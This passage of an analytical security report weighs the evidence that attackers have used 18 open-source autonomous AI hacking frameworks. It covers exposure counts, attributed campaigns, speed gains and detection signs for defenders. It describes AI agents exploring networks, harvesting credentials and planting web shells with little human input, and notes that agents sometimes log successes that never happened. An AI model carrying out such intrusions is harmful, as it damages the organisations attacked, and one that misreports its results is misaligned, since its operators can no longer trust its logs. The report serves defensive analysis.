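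The highest figure is 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, which Reyes (2026) reports in *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government* from scanning data for 1 June to 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) credits the count to The Hacker News.

| Package | Date or period in 2026 | Unit | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI | 20–26 January | Internet addresses | 21 | Team Cymru |
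| ARTEX | 5 November | Hosts | 1,465 | Lake |
| ARTEX | Early November | Deployments with no password | Over 800 | Сизов |
| PentAGI | 13 November | Reachable copies | Over 700 | Cisco Talos |
| ARTEX | After 13 November | Addresses that might host it | About 4,100 | Arete |
| ARTEX | 1 June–24 November | Control pages seen at any time | 8,427 | Reyes |

These numbers don't form a single growth curve because Censys took a snapshot, while the count of 8,427 includes every control page that appeared at any time, even for a day. Rented servers often get a new address when restarted, so one copy of ARTEX could be counted several times in the 8,427.

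The long count is still useful for showing when the pages appeared. Of the 8,427 pages, 7,596 first appeared after Autumn-27 withdrew the original on 8 October. ARTEX came out on 26 July, so about 80 new pages appeared each week before the withdrawal and more than 1,100 a week after it. Withdrawing the code did not stop people from setting up new servers. But the big public warnings began in late October, and many security researchers would then have started a copy to see how it worked, which would look much the same in the data as a surge in criminal use.

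In late November, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre said that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had "almost doubled" since October, according to The Hacker News. That could mean a rise from 50 to almost 100 or from 5,000 to almost 10,000, and "AI agents" may include much more than attack frameworks.

Neither the Swiss statement nor Talos's count of PentAGI copies shows how many attackers use the packages. Silas Cutler, the lead security researcher at Censys, said that authorised testers run many of the exposed ARTEX servers. Teachers and students presumably run others, and some owners have probably forgotten about theirs. Cutler also pointed out that ARTEX doesn't need to be reachable from the internet. A careful attacker would hide the control page, so scans mostly find careless owners, whatever their purpose.

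The number of servers also doesn't measure the number of attackers. One group can run dozens of servers, or attack hundreds of organisations from a single server. Anyone could open the 800 deployments that had no password, so the person launching an attack from one of them might not be its owner.

There is weak evidence that attackers ran a fair number of the ARTEX servers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies were alongside other malicious tools, which would be roughly 140 servers. Professional testers sometimes use the same tools to imitate criminals, so those servers did not necessarily belong to attackers. CrowdStrike, a US security company, did link one exposed server to attacks on South Korean finance. It attributed the attacks to a Chinese-speaking hacker, partly because the hacker had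 left a directory open on the server that held ARTEX.

### Cairn

Three days after Merket's article, Unit 42 published the most complete account of attackers using one of the packages, Cairn. In August and September, attackers used it in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Mirko Zorz reports that the researchers think one person or a small team carried out all the operations, with attempts against the 19 organisations within two weeks. The researchers have "moderate confidence" that the attackers were collecting intelligence for interests connected to China.

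Seven of the targets belonged to the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. The damage varied a lot. At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. At an industry standards body, the attackers obtained dozens of working passwords and overwrote a document in a live ballot. They created their own administrator accounts at a semiconductor company. The 10 also seem to include a much smaller case, a defence policy programme where an open sign-up feature exposed about 500 user records.

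The attackers used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 model for 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro for four. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) describes the GLM and DeepSeek models as open-source, so the attackers did not need access to the leading American models.

The attackers did more preparation than their one-line goals suggest. They loaded one task with a supplier's gateway addresses and shared passwords, and they ran a customised fork of Cairn from a server in Hong Kong. The fork included a pack of attack procedures that the public version lacks. Someone who typed the same goals into the public version might have got into fewer than 10 organisations.

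The true success rate may be lower than the roughly half implied by "10 of 19". EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the researchers could not match every operation to a particular target. Any operations aimed at organisations that nobody has identified probably failed. Some of the evidence also comes from Cairn's own logs, and agents sometimes record successes that never happened, as the ARTEX agents did with stolen cryptocurrency, though Unit 42 had good reason to check the larger claims.

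Amazon also found Cairn, tying it to the November attacks on universities. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) places those attacks in Asia and attributes them to Chinese hackers. Google reported Cairn's use against the US aerospace industry. Three large companies with different customers and data have reported the same package within a few weeks, which is strong evidence that Cairn is in real use. Still, only a few groups may be behind the attacks, since the Unit 42 and Amazon cases both point towards China and neither account rules out an overlap between the attackers.

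### ARTEX

ARTEX has the longest record of misuse. On 21 October, nine days before Google's *ARTEX and Friends*, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX after compromising a cloud backup service. The service was run by ConnectWise, a US software supplier, and breaking into a supplier can give attackers a way into its customers' systems. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers. Reyes and YAC News, describing Microsoft's report, do not say how many of those attempts worked.

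The FBI repeated this case in its alert of 13 November and reported that, in some intrusions, the attackers gained access to a privileged account (one with wide powers, such as an administrator's) in under three hours. Newspapers quoted this figure widely. YAC News traces it to Microsoft, so the FBI and Microsoft are not independent sources for it. According to Reyes, the figure describes several of Storm-0940's attacks, timed from when the group first targeted a victim. It may not include the time the group took to compromise the victims' supplier beforehand.

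Greig reports that Canadian officials also handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged cloud access in less than three hours. The officials may have seen different attacks, which would make the figure more reliable, or they may have been helping Canadian victims of the same campaign.

The attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI credits the findings to CrowdStrike, the security company Zscaler and CERT-EU, the European Union's response team. CrowdStrike had seen the attacker's server, so this is among the best-supported links between ARTEX and a successful theft. Сизов dates the attacks to September and Le Fil IA to early October. Both could be right, since there was more than one wave.

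CrowdStrike also tied ARTEX to an October campaign by a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine. That rate of under 5% is not directly comparable with the rate of about half in the Cairn campaign, because Unit 42 counted any access or stolen data as a success, while CrowdStrike's nine are only the places where the attackers installed something. Vapor Panda may have read files at many others. Still, a targeted organisation was not necessarily breached, and reports on the campaign can easily blur the difference.

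The other cases involve several kinds of attacker, including Storm-3358 and the credential hunters in Microsoft's report of 5 November. Talos says that financially motivated criminals and China-linked groups account for most of the use, with targets in government, finance, cryptocurrency, telecommunications, defence and pharmaceuticals. In late November Microsoft reported that well-known Chinese state groups had started using it. Reyes adds that attackers running ARTEX broke into European Commission systems that handle staff records, medical reimbursements and translations, but doesn't name the investigator who identified the software.

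On 5 December, the FBI issued a second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). It describes ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift", refers to "ARTEX and other SI frameworks" without naming the others, and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the FBI named neither the agencies that had been attacked nor the groups responsible, so the announcement adds little to the list of confirmed cases.

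### The breach of a US intelligence system

Several reports link the frameworks to a November breach of an intelligence system belonging to the Central Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If ARTEX was involved, this would be its most serious known use, but there is little public evidence that it was.

Le Fil IA makes the strongest claim, that ARTEX struck South Korean banks, then the European Commission, then several major American intelligence agencies. An AI system wrote this summary from someone else's article, and the summary names no investigator for the American part. Otto, an experienced security journalist, writes more cautiously that the breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, an education non-profit, "have all been linked to use of these frameworks". Otto doesn't say who made the link or which framework was involved in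 which breach.

Greig covered the same CISA alert on the same day and mentioned the breach only as background, among many recent incidents at American institutions, without connecting it to ARTEX or any other package. Neither CISA's alert nor the FBI's announcement of 5 December identifies a breached agency.

ARTEX may well have been the tool used against the CIA system. Federal agencies were dealing with "numerous" attacks that involved such frameworks, and investigators encountered ARTEX most often. But this report counts an intrusion only if a named firm or agency has reported that the package was used in it, and nobody has publicly done so for this one. The tally below therefore omits it from ARTEX's record. This does not change ARTEX's rating, which already rests on several better cases.

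### PentAGI

PentAGI is much less well documented than Cairn. The main source is Google's report of 16 November, which is mainly about a home-made attack system but also covers open-source frameworks. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google had seen frameworks including Cairn and PentAGI "in activity targeting" an aerospace organisation in the United States and organisations across Asia.

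That wording does not establish which tool was used where. Greig connects Cairn with the aerospace case, so the attackers may have used PentAGI only in Asia, or they may have used both tools against the same victims. The attacks in which PentAGI was "targeting" somebody may also have failed. Two weeks later, CISA issued an alert that supports the basic finding, listing PentAGI among the frameworks the agency has seen attackers use to speed up intrusions.

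No investigator has published a PentAGI case that says how many victims there were, how long the attack lasted or what the attackers took. More than 700 copies are reachable, so the testing tool is probably quite popular, and the small number of reported attacks may mean that most of its users are honest. Investigators may also have recognised PentAGI less often than they recognised ARTEX.

### CyberStrikeAI

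In early 2026 an attacker broke into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, which many organisations use to control traffic into their networks. On 4 March, months before ARTEX existed, CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026) reported that the security company Team Cymru had linked CyberStrikeAI to the attacker.

The evidence links CyberStrikeAI to the attacker, which is a little weaker than linking it to the break-ins. The attacker may have used it for every intrusion, for a few of them or only for experiments. Team Cymru also found CyberStrikeAI running at 21 internet addresses between 20 and 26 January, mostly in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Will Thomas of Team Cymru saw this as a "sharp increase in operational usage", since the project had only appeared on GitHub the previous November. But usage started from zero, so almost any number would be a sharp increase, and some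 of the 21 addresses may have belonged to testers.

Kaspersky's November report on the attacks against schools and universities is firmer evidence because it describes how the attackers used CyberStrikeAI to take over whole networks. The Kaspersky researchers said the hidden program on a victim's machine was no longer "a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". Team Cymru and Kaspersky investigated different attacks at different times of the year, so the evidence that CyberStrikeAI has been used in attacks does not depend on one investigator being right.

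The Italian and Swiss agencies included CyberStrikeAI in their warnings in late November, and CISA did the same on 1 December.

### HexStrike AI and the other thirteen

HexStrike AI is counted among the misused packages solely because of one sentence in CISA's alert of 1 December, which lists "HexStrike" among the frameworks that CISA has observed attackers using. The sentence deserves some weight because CISA responds to incidents at federal agencies and can examine the evidence directly, but it includes no victim, date or explanation of what HexStrike AI contributed. A mid-November Talos article about attackers' growing use of such tools also covered HexStrike AI, but described only its design and the programs it connects to.

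HexStrike AI may also be unusually hard to identify, because it relies on another AI program, such as Claude Code, to choose each step. An investigator who finds traces of its security tools might describe the incident as an attack that used Claude Code, or not notice that an AI system was involved.

CyberStrike is the only one of the remaining 13 packages that may be connected to a real campaign, the FortiBleed attacks on firewalls. No investigator has confirmed the connection.

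The other 12 packages are PentestGPT, PentestAgent, AutoPentester, VulnBot, RedAmon, MAPTA, Strix, Shannon, BugTraceAI, Nebula, hackingBuddyGPT and CAI. CISA, Google and the Italian and Swiss agencies are not known to have named any of them in connection with attacks. This is unsurprising for the research prototypes, which are awkward to run, and for Shannon's free edition, which needs source code.

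This explanation fits Strix and CAI less well, because both are well documented and anyone could download them in 2025. Strix's users may be mostly developers checking their own software, as its maker intends. Attackers may also prefer packages like ARTEX that can work across a whole network, while Strix concentrates on websites and application code. Or they may use Strix without leaving traces that an investigator would connect with it.

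### Incidents without a named package

Governments often know that an AI agent took part in an attack but don't say which agent or how many such attacks there have been. CISA has said only that there were "numerous" incidents across federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. When The Record asked how many federal agencies had been affected, a CISA spokesperson declined to answer.

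According to Reyes, Switzerland's cyber security centre had confirmed five attacks that involved AI agents, four of which were break-ins. Two were against operators of critical infrastructure, and none caused major disruption. Five is few compared with the thousands of exposed servers, but Switzerland is a small country and the centre counted only attacks in which it could confirm an agent's involvement. The count would also miss victims who never noticed an attack or never reported it.

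Companies that help victims after a cyberattack told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The increase is consistent with a rapid spread of agentic tools, but breaches can rise for other reasons, such as a newly discovered flaw in popular software. The companies did not say how many of the extra breaches involved an AI agent or any of these 18 packages.

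The case that Italy's agency described in detail involved DeepSeek Harness, which is not on Merket's list. A coordinating agent assigned tasks to five others, and together they compromised large numbers of systems within hours. Any estimate of agentic attacks based only on the 18 packages would omit this campaign.

### Why some tools get named

Investigators can name a package only if it leaves recognisable traces, as ARTEX often does. In its announcement of 5 December, the FBI mentions that the word "artex" appears in file names and in the labels on the software's requests. It also warns that rapid requests to many services at once can come from ARTEX or from other frameworks, so speed alone doesn't identify ARTEX. A renamed fork, a little-known package or a general coding agent with some private instructions is less likely to appear in a report under its real name.

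Publicity strengthens this bias. Microsoft, Google and the FBI have published advice on recognising ARTEX, so investigators can check old and new cases for it, but nobody has published comparable advice for BugTraceAI. Journalists also know that readers have heard of ARTEX, which may be why someone summarising a breach "linked to these frameworks" calls it an ARTEX breach.

The companies that investigate attacks mostly see attacks on their own customers, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. A bank or a defence supplier is much more likely than a village school to have a firm like CrowdStrike study its logs, so attacks on small organisations are probably undercounted for every package. One intrusion can also be counted more than once, because the FBI, the press and other governments repeat what a company has found. Microsoft's ConnectWise case, for example, appears in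 nearly every account of ARTEX.

The lack of reports of attackers using Strix is decent evidence that they are not using it on the scale of ARTEX, but poor evidence that they have never used it. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance of naming the package used in any one intrusion, independent of the others. If attackers had used a package in ten intrusions, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that nobody had named it. After 50 intrusions, the chance would be about 0.5%. The 10% figure is invented, and the real one surely differs between packages, but the chance that nobody has named a package should still fall as attackers use it more.

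Reports also lag behind the intrusions they describe. The Cairn operations took place in August and September, but Unit 42 did not publish its findings until 12 November. On the day of Merket's article, no detailed Cairn case was available, although attackers had been using the package for about three months. In early December, reports on intrusions from October and November were probably still to come, perhaps including the first for some of the 12 packages that had none.

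### Tally of the eighteen

The table separates the evidence that was public on 9 November 2026, when Merket's article appeared, from what investigators added by 5 December.

| Package | Public by 9 November | Added by 5 December | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Microsoft's ConnectWise, exposed-credential and banking cases; South Korean finance | FBI and CISA alerts | Strong: several investigators, detailed cases |
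| Cairn | Probably named by Google, without a detailed case | Campaigns described by Unit 42 and Amazon; Google's aerospace case; CISA | Strong: several investigators, detailed cases |
| CyberStrikeAI | Team Cymru's link to the FortiGate attacker | Kaspersky's education case; CISA | Fairly strong: two separate campaigns |
| PentAGI | Probably named by Google, without a detailed case | Google's report of 16 November; CISA | Moderate: two investigators, few details |
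| HexStrike AI | No confirmed case | CISA | Limited: one agency, no details |
| CyberStrike | Unconfirmed references in FortiBleed reporting | Nothing firmer | Unconfirmed |
| PentestGPT, PentestAgent, AutoPentester, VulnBot, RedAmon, MAPTA, Strix, Shannon, BugTraceAI, Nebula, hackingBuddyGPT, CAI | None known | None known | No known report |

Two of the dates are uncertain. Kaspersky published its case in November, possibly before the 9th. If so, the evidence for CyberStrikeAI was already fairly strong when Merket wrote. Cox's article lists Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI as frameworks that Google had noted hackers using. Google most likely noted this in *ARTEX and Friends* on 30 October.

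On 9 November, between two and four of the 18 packages had some documented misuse, and only ARTEX had several detailed cases. Less than four weeks later, five did have some documented misuse. Merket's list therefore pointed defenders towards some tools before much evidence about them was public, but it gave the same prominence to 13 others that still had no confirmed misuse in early December.

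## Whether the packages reduce the skill and time an attack takes

Intruders have used at least five of the packages, but a skilled intruder could have broken into many of the same places without them. The packages would be a greater danger if they also let unskilled people attack, or let one person attack many more targets. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) makes the usual argument that AI reduces the skill, cost and time needed to find and exploit flaws, and so can "turn rare expertise into commodity capabilities".

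Applied to the packages, the argument has three premises:

1. The packages do technical work that used to require an expert.
2. People without that expertise can run them.
3. The packages work much faster than a person.

If all three are true, more people can attack more targets in less time. There is good evidence that agents do expert work quickly, but much less evidence that beginners can use them to carry out a successful attack. Adkins and colleagues themselves expected the most skilled attackers to keep an advantage for now.

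They also mention that Check Point had reported on hackers using HexStrike AI in September 2025. This is a second-hand account without a named victim, but it means CISA's alert is not the only report of HexStrike AI's misuse.

### The technical work

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, is Unit 42's study of attackers who had used autonomous agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that the researchers tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September, against targets that included governments, manufacturers and schools. In every campaign, the attackers first planted a web shell, a hidden page through which an intruder can send commands to a web server, and then handed the attack to an agent.

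The agents explored networks, collected credentials and moved between machines. One agent tried five ways of getting fuller control of a machine after earlier attempts failed. Another used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server. Within two minutes it began planting web shells there, eventually in more than 40 places. Many human intruders know one of those operating systems much better than the other.

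A competent professional could have done most of this work. The agents relied on familiar open-source tools and publicly known flaws. The agents that Cairn directed against universities in November found a flaw that nobody had reported, which is harder than using a known one.

None of the 18 packages appears in Faisal's account of the study or in The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*. The attackers may have used one of them, a general coding agent or a tool they built themselves, so the study is evidence about agents in general. It probably applies to ARTEX and Cairn, which do similar work inside networks, but less to a website tester such as Strix.

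### How much time an agent saves

In one of the campaigns, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, spread over two days. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. The median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds when a person was in control to 1.4 seconds after an agent took over.

The Jerusalem Post combines two of these figures and reports that the attackers entered 800 commands in 140 minutes, or one every 1.4 seconds. At that rate, 800 commands would take less than 19 minutes. Over 140 minutes, the average is one every 10.5 seconds, or somewhat less if the agent repeated any commands. Both of Unit 42's figures can be right, because an agent may send a burst of commands and then wait a long time for a scan to finish. People pause too, so the agent's average speed advantage could be larger or smaller than 17-fold.

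The time between commands is also a poor measure of progress. For example, an agent that needs 40 commands at 1.4 seconds each would take 56 seconds, slightly longer than an expert who finds the same thing with two commands at 23.9 seconds each.

The length of a whole intrusion is a better measure. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, describes one case in which an attacker used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications, along with other weaknesses, in less than ten hours. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, thought this would have taken at least ten days before AI. Unit 42 later estimated about two weeks in the account it published on 2 September.

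Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, checked that account against its first version. The attacker used only known weaknesses and left the victim an 80-page audit of its security. Unit 42 first called the case a ransomware attack, then corrected this to an intrusion the next day. The attacker had demanded a ransom, but ransomware also locks the victim's files.

According to OODA Loop's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker said during the ransom negotiations that they had used leading AI models and agentic frameworks made for attacks. They apparently didn't name any, but one of the 18 packages could be among them. An extortionist also has a reason to exaggerate when negotiating.

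Nobody timed a human team doing the same job, so the estimated time saving depends on Rubin's judgement. The agents would be 24 times as fast if the ten days means round-the-clock work, and eight times as fast if it means eight-hour working days. Even an eightfold speedup is a big change for a defender who expects to have a week to notice an intruder.

The time saved is smaller if people still do part of the work. As an invented example, suppose an attack takes 40 hours by hand. Choosing the target, getting in and making use of what is stolen take 15 hours, and working through the network takes 25. If an agent does the network part 17 times as fast, the total falls to about 16.5 hours, so the whole attack is about 2.4 times as fast. The attacker could save more time by starting on the next target while the agent works, but would still spend 15 hours on each one.

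### What the operator still needs to know

Someone who can type a goal into ARTEX may not know which organisation to attack, how to get the access an agent needs, or how to profit from the results. In Unit 42's campaigns, people set the objectives, provided the initial access and made the strategic decisions, such as telling an agent to attack a payment system.

Most of the prompts were simple, and the attackers edited them as the attacks went on. A simple prompt doesn't mean its writer was a beginner. An order to target the payment system is short, but the person giving it knows what such a system contains and what to do with the data.

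The attackers in the Cairn campaign also did some of the preparation themselves. The ARTEX operator who targeted cryptocurrency never made money from the agents' findings.

Collecting a ransom can also take people a lot of time. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a US company that agreed to pay a criminal gang in the autumn. The gang replied, "We are too busy currently," and asked the company to wait. It is unclear whether the gang used AI, but faster break-ins would only have left more victims waiting to pay.

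The best evidence that beginners can get results is Alias Robotics' trial of CAI in bug bounty programmes, in which some of the successful users were not security professionals. However, bug bounty programmes specify what participants may attack and pay them for what they find, so those users didn't have to solve the problems a criminal has before and after a break-in. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about beginners because they measure the package and its model, not the person using them.

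The packages probably help most when someone already has the other skills an attack takes. A fraudster who knows how to sell stolen records but has never broken into a network could gain a great deal from ARTEX. Someone with neither skill may end up looking for a tutor, like the people seeking one on Russian-language forums.

### Google's "exploit_agent"

Google's report of 16 November contains the strongest evidence that agents can work without an operator. Otto reports that Google's analysts believe Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first cyberattack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. The system, called "exploit_agent", is home-made and is not on Merket's list.

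exploit_agent watches widely used software for security updates, works out which flaw an update repairs, writes an exploit for it and attacks systems that still lack the update. It therefore automates the break-in itself, which people arranged in all the campaigns Unit 42 reported. In August, Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42 told reporters that fully agentic attacks were not far off, but that attackers were still using AI "piece by piece by piece".

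Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, notes that exploit_agent works on flaws that a software maker has already disclosed and repaired. An attacker can use the repair to locate the flaw, which makes it easier to find a way in. An organisation that had installed the update would have been safe from that exploit.

"No human at any stage" describes only the intrusion. Somebody first had to set up the system, give it access to AI models and choose which software it would watch. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A person may have chosen these sites, or they may simply be the ones that used the software. Investigators also found scripts on the server for guessing passwords, exploring networks and deleting other attackers' web shells, but it is unclear whether exploit_agent ran them by itself.

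It is also hard to tell how well the system worked. Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded, and some AI-written exploits failed (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The stolen data shows that the operation had victims, but not that each of those attacks ran without help.

Google expects such frameworks to spread, partly because of their "low barrier to entry". An instruction in a configuration file is slight evidence for this. It told users to enter their keys for AI services in the file and not in a chat. Chatbots give this sort of advice when they write code for somebody, so the hackers may have had AI build much of the system. But they may instead have written the note themselves for colleagues or customers. The barrier is also higher for some groups, such as the one that failed to build a framework with Gemini.

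### More attacks or more complex ones

Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, thinks AI has given attackers speed and scale but not sophistication. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports on a talk she gave in Dublin two days after Merket's article. Larson called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense", and said AI "is only as good as its operator".

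Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that doesn't work or does something other than what its code comments describe. One criminal group, TA4903, used to send convincing emails impersonating US government bodies. Since it adopted AI tools, its messages often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some are blank. In another case, attackers used language models to write an exploit for a chain of three browser flaws from the notes that came with the fixes. The exploit often misbehaved and created so much activity that defenders could easily spot it.

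Much of this evidence concerns emails and programs that a model wrote and nobody checked. An agent can run its own program, detect that it failed and try again, as some did in Unit 42's campaigns. Larson's examples are therefore more relevant to careless use of chatbots than to ARTEX or Cairn.

Other researchers broadly agree with Larson about methods. John Hultquist of Google said that attackers were mostly going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". THE Journal's summary of research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), reached the same conclusion. Stolen credentials, phishing and badly configured systems were still among the main risks.

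On 21 October, software makers released two repairs to PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, but Google's analysts found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Some may have come from researchers or people looking for attention, so the failures don't show how often criminals' exploits work. An attacker who could pick out a working exploit would also need only one.

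Some evidence suggests that attacks are also becoming more advanced. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. August may have been unusual, and the count doesn't show how many of these flaws AI found. But there are clearly plenty of undiscovered flaws left to find. Unit 42's own research system, NOVA, examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, nearly all of them previously unreported. If attackers can build something similar, Larson's description may not stay accurate for long.

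### Whether volume is enough

An attack doesn't have to be sophisticated to take up a defender's time. Adkins and colleagues argued that agents need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reports that a team at the security company Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of the broken PHP exploits to see which posed a real threat to customers.

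Investigations have also become bigger. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Axios in late October that cases one consultant could once handle now needed five to 20 people. The company was moving staff from other projects, and its subcontractors had no spare capacity either. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) described a similar shortage in mid-November. Greg Davison had spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and the response firms Davison asked for help were full.

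The Reuters report drew on 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most described a steep rise in October, but a few did not.

| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times the number a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on a year earlier |
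| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on a year earlier; severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier; billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. But requests for help are a less reliable measure than incidents, because a victim that one firm turns away will call another. Calls to GuidePoint Security from regular customers rose fivefold, but many of those customers may only have wanted to know whether the PHP flaws affected them.

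The firms did not count attacks by agents separately, and the PHP flaws alone would have made October a busy month. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. He described the rise as part of a year-long climb, mostly in lower-level intrusions.

Rapid7's numbers are what we would expect if AI had made ordinary attacks easier without making the worst ones more common. Ordinary attacks are still a serious problem when incident responders have no room for new cases. A company that can't find anyone to investigate may leave even a mediocre intruder in its network for days, and an agent that runs hundreds of commands in an afternoon can do a lot in that time. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that Palo Alto's researchers expect security teams to need structural changes to cope with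 the workload.

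## What defenders can do with a list of names

Defenders could use Merket's list to look for attackers' servers on the internet, to recognise an attack in progress, or to find copies of the packages inside their own organisations. The names are most useful for finding internal copies and least useful during an attack, because the package runs on the attacker's machine and the victim sees only its effects.

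### Finding an attacker's server

A search for a control page's title, like the one Cisco Talos ran for PentAGI, misses any copy whose operator has changed the title. The Hacker News reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) that the security company Intezer searched for ARTEX's favicon, the small picture that a browser shows beside a page's title. Every build has the same favicon, including the English translation and renamed forks such as ScopeWeaver, so this search also finds copies that no longer use the ARTEX name.

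Different searches still produce very different counts. On 5 November Check Point reported 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them live. About a week later, Unit 42 reported just over 600 ARTEX hosts and more than 1,300 CyberStrikeAI hosts, according to OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of Unit 42's advice. Yet The Hacker News, relying on favicon counts, describes ARTEX as by far the most widely deployed framework of its kind. Some of these searches must have missed many servers or counted too many, so defenders shouldn't treat any one company's list as complete.

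The lists also go out of date quickly. The median ARTEX console in Intezer's data stayed reachable for eight days, and only about one in six lasted 30 days or more. If a security company and its customers needed a week to confirm new addresses and load them into firewalls, nearly half of the consoles would already be unreachable, and the customers might be blocking addresses that now belong to somebody else.

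Old addresses are still worth comparing with past records. A match could show that an ARTEX server contacted the organisation in September, before anyone there had heard of the package, although the server might have belonged to a researcher.

Finding servers is most useful to hosting companies, which can switch off a rented machine, and to investigators, who may learn what an operator is doing if they find a badly secured console. Most organisations can only block the server's address.

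### Recognising an attack in progress

Antivirus software on a victim's computer can't find ARTEX, because the framework stays on the attacker's server and sends requests from there. In the college example, the print server's records would show that a guest signed in and opened a document, but nothing in them would identify Cairn or ARTEX.

Some requests carry a name, such as the "artex" labels the FBI described. Security staff call such a trace an indicator of compromise. Other indicators include the address of a known attack server and a file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. An indicator usually belongs to one version of a package or one attacker's equipment, so it may stop matching when somebody alters a fork. ReversingLabs found that the agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. In the Italian case, Otto reports, agents wrote some of their malicious code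 during the attack, so no earlier victim could have supplied a fingerprint for it.

Behaviour varies less between forks because it follows from how agents work. Unit 42 treats three behaviours as hallmarks of ARTEX: it waits for the model and then acts quickly, checks credentials rapidly, and corrects itself. The Hacker News adds sign-in attempts exactly one second apart and an application that grants itself new credentials.

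CISA advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine sending it. Such traffic may come from an agent contacting outside services or sending out stolen data. Any of these signs could expose DeepSeek Harness, Hephaestus or a home-made system that nobody has named.

Ordinary software also works in bursts, such as during backups, updates and authorised scans. Suppose a company has 20,000 harmless bursts a day and its detection rule wrongly flags one in 1,000. Its analysts would get 20 false alarms a day. If the rule also required a disabled security tool, and one in 100 of those false alarms met that condition by chance, they would get one false alarm every five days. These numbers are invented, and the real improvement would probably be smaller because a software update can cause a burst and disable a security tool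 at the same time. The stricter rule would also miss some attacks.

It is unclear how conspicuous the agents are. Unit 42 describes their traffic as noisy, and *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for the view that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed. But *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon executives think attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

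Both views could be right about different stages of an attack. Thousands of password guesses from outside are easy to notice, but an agent that signs in with an employee's stolen password may look like that employee until it does something the employee never does.

### What CISA and the security companies advise

CISA's alert of 30 November names five frameworks but gives no addresses or file fingerprints for them, and its advice does not depend on the names. This fits CISA's judgement that the frameworks speed up and widen attacks without changing attackers' methods. Defences that worked against those methods before should therefore still be useful, and CISA recommends layering them.

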